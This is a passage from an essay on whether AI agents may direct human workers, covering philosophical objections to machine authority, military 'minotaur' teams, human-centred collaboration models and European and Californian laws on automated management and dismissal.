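An appeal also doesn't address every complaint. The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that whether algorithmic power is justified depends on what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Even if a delivery company's software sends riders on sensible routes and a manager promptly corrects its mistakes, a rider could object that the company alone wrote the rules and can change them. Giving riders a say in the rules might answer that objection, but a better explanation of the rider's route wouldn't. Lazar also argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole community, which has to judge whether they are governing legitimately.

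### Knowing better and being in charge

Other critics of Raz deny that good outcomes can give anyone a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore in charge. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know what a stranger should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to order him to eat it.

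Raz can answer that people have reason to choose their own food, but this doesn't cover every case. Suppose a rival rescue service's agent, which has slightly better wall sensors, starts sending the medic instructions. She would be unwise to ignore a good warning, but calling that disobedience seems strange, because she never joined that service and nobody with power over her put its agent in charge.

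The example suggests that accuracy gives people a reason to follow an agent's guidance, but a right to command requires more, such as consent, a contract or a fair procedure for choosing leaders. An organisation can supply these and then delegate some of its authority to the agent. This delegation is easier to defend when the principal is accountable and people can appeal the agent's decisions, but these safeguards don't show that the agent has authority of its own.

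### Machines that direct soldiers

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct human soldiers in many future teams. This reverses the "centaur" model that military writers often imagine, in which a human directs machines. They reason that computers have become good at sorting information and making plans, while robots still struggle to move through rubble or handle unfamiliar objects. An army that gave each job to the human or machine that did it better might therefore let software decide where a squad goes and send people there.

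Competition would also push armies toward letting software command. An army that insists on human decisions may lose to one whose software reacts faster than its officers. A commander might also find it hard to justify rejecting a system whose orders kept more soldiers alive.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily contradict Sparrow and Henschke's view, because they predict what armies will do, whereas the directive sets requirements for weapons. It may not cover unarmed software that tells infantry which ridge to occupy. An army could comply with the directive and still drift toward machine command if officers routinely approved the software's plans.

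War is also a difficult case for the service conception. A soldier may be ordered to hold a bridge so that others can escape, knowing he will probably die. Software might estimate better than any officer how many lives this would save. But the estimate can't establish that anyone may demand such a sacrifice from him. That depends on the duties he accepted and on the political authority behind the army. Soldiers must also refuse clearly unlawful orders, so they need enough information about a machine's order to tell whether it is clearly unlawful.

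### The case for human-led teams

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* that people should lead however capable the agents become. They rank machines from level 0, simple tools without AI, to level 5, agents that learn by themselves, show personality and collaborate with others. Even a level 5 agent may adjust only operational goals, while people define the fundamental goals, make the critical decisions and keep final authority. In the earthquake search, the agent could change the order in which its drones cover the northern streets, but the dispatcher would decide whether to abandon the north.

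Gao and colleagues worry that people could lose control over AI if they treat it as a teammate. They also argue that giving people the final decision in an emergency prevents losses from disagreements between operator and machine. Teams do need a way to settle such disagreements quickly, but a rule that favours the machine can also do this, as the rule for TCAS does. The need for a single final authority therefore doesn't show that a person should hold it.

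The chapter also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, in which combinations of people and AI did not on average outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. Other research in the chapter suggests that mixed teams respond more slowly than human teams to unforeseen events.

These findings give little support to human leadership as such. If a human-AI team does no better than its best member, and the AI is the best member at some task, performance alone favours leaving that task to the AI. Mixed teams respond slowly to surprises, but dividing leadership differently might make this problem better or worse.

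The position therefore seems to rest mainly on the principle that AI should serve human purposes and stay under human control. If it rested on performance, more capable agents would be given more authority, but the limit on final authority is the same at level 5 as at lower levels. Many people would accept the principle, but it allows for several arrangements. For example, an organisation could keep control of an agent's goals and limits while letting the agent direct employees within them.

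Farhadi and colleagues use both kinds of argument for human control. One is that machines lack common sense, which is a matter of performance and may change. The other is the user's feeling of being in control, which matters however capable the machine is. This second argument is strong for the robotic arms they discuss, because a patient steering such an arm has his own goal. If the arm fetches a cup other than the one he wants, it has failed, even if it moves smoothly.

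The argument is weaker for a team, because one person's leadership limits another's control. Putting the dispatcher in charge preserves her feeling of control, but the medic follows orders whether a person or an automated agent leads. The medic may still be freer under a person if a person is easier to persuade, but that depends on whether she can contest orders rather than on who gives them.

Human leadership can also become leadership in name only. Gao and colleagues describe an "AI first" approach to dividing work, in which people get only the tasks that agents cannot complete. They also want systems to monitor the user and the situation to recognise when control should switch. If a dispatcher rarely does the work and the agent decides when to call them in, the dispatcher could have final authority without the knowledge to use it. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, people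 caught fewer of the machines' mistakes as autonomy rose.

The chapter mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. For instance, the agent could fly the drones without help while the dispatcher can change the search area, see the effect at once and undo the change.

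### What the law leaves to people

Laws on automated management treat the machine as a tool that an employer or other organisation uses, and they place the duties on that organisation. They do not address whether a machine could hold authority of its own. They differ on which decisions must involve a person.

| Law | Decisions that require a person | Directions a machine may give | Status in December 2026 |
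|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Instructions with smaller effects, and recommendations that a person properly considers | In application since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's contract or account, or anything equally harmful | Job assignments, prices and working time, with explanation and review | National laws due on 2 December 2026, most of them late |
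| EU AI Act, employment rules | None in particular, but people must oversee high-risk systems | Task assignments, evaluations and recommendations | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Job assignments, schedules and recommendations to discipline or dismiss | Signed, operative from 1 July 2027 |

Other laws, such as those on discrimination and working hours, also apply. For example, a machine may set schedules under SB 947, but they must still follow California's rules on rest days.

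### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

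Many of an agent's decisions fall between a dismissal, which clearly has legal effects, and an instruction to restock a shelf, which does not. Sending a driver to one passenger instead of another may matter little once, but hundreds of such choices could determine the driver's income.

Courts have made it harder for employers to avoid the limits on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one with a click. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Earlier that year, in a case brought by Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone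 could count as the decision if the manager never seriously considers rejecting it.

### Platform workers in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. Its rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account. Software may support that decision and may still assign jobs, set prices and organise working time.

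Platforms must tell workers the main parameters the software uses and how much each one counts. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision the software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so. When a platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

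The directive also requires the platform to have enough people overseeing the software, to give them the authority to override it, and not to punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how the software's decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

These rules address much of the objection about accountability. They also address some of Lazar's concern about who makes the rules, since platforms must consult employees' representatives before substantially changing the software. They offer less protection against orders that put a rider in immediate danger, such as an instruction to take an icy road. Platforms may not use the software in ways that endanger their employees, but a review takes two weeks, which is too long to stop such an order.

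Most countries missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written the directive into national law, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays a later EUobserver report, adds Lithuania to the countries that finished on time. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that on the day of the deadline the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so many must wait for national laws before they can rely on the new rights.

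The directive also leaves out most ordinary workplaces. A café with an AI manager would probably not count as a digital labour platform if it served customers only in person, so its staff would have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law for now.

### The AI Act's employment rules

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of workplaces. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or assign tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. The rule on assigning tasks would probably cover an agent that gives a medic the hardest streets because she has worked fastest, but it might not cover one that sends the nearest medic to a building.

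Employers that use high-risk systems will have to inform the workers concerned and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not require a person to make each decision, so an agent could assign work all day under supervision. Any requirement for a human decision under the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive still applies.

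These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, changed the timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the category of high-risk uses that includes employment.

### Dismissal in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. Its sponsor had promoted it as the first such law in the United States, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

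The employer may still rely primarily on the system's output if a person corroborates it. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't confirm the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

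SB 947 is more specific about how a person should check the software's recommendation than the European directive, which just requires a human decision on dismissal. But the Californian check could still be shallow. An agent like Luna both keeps the attendance records and recommends the dismissal, so a reviewer could confirm the agent's conclusion using the agent's own records. An independent check would mean asking the employee and their colleagues what happened.

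Enforcement is modest, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, although the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek other remedies in court. Once these officials show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Earlier versions of the bill, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves and obtain a copy of the past 12 months of their data, but the final version dropped both provisions.

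Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill in 2025. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it would burden businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" with notification requirements. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill also covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors. The narrower law allows an agent to decide whom to interview, who works on Sunday and who gets the worst tasks, unless another law forbids it. An employee could resign over these decisions, and the employer would then have no dismissal to corroborate.

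### Limits on what an agent may monitor

Some laws restrict the information an agent can use to lead, including the physiological signals that can trigger adaptive automation. The European Union directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes, but its preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion.

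California will have a similar rule from January 2027. According to National Law Review, AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or to collect data from an employee's nervous system. There is an exception for safety, but its scope is uncertain. A rescue service that wanted its agent to take over work from a tired dispatcher would face less legal risk if the agent counted her unanswered radio calls than if it tried to infer her mood.
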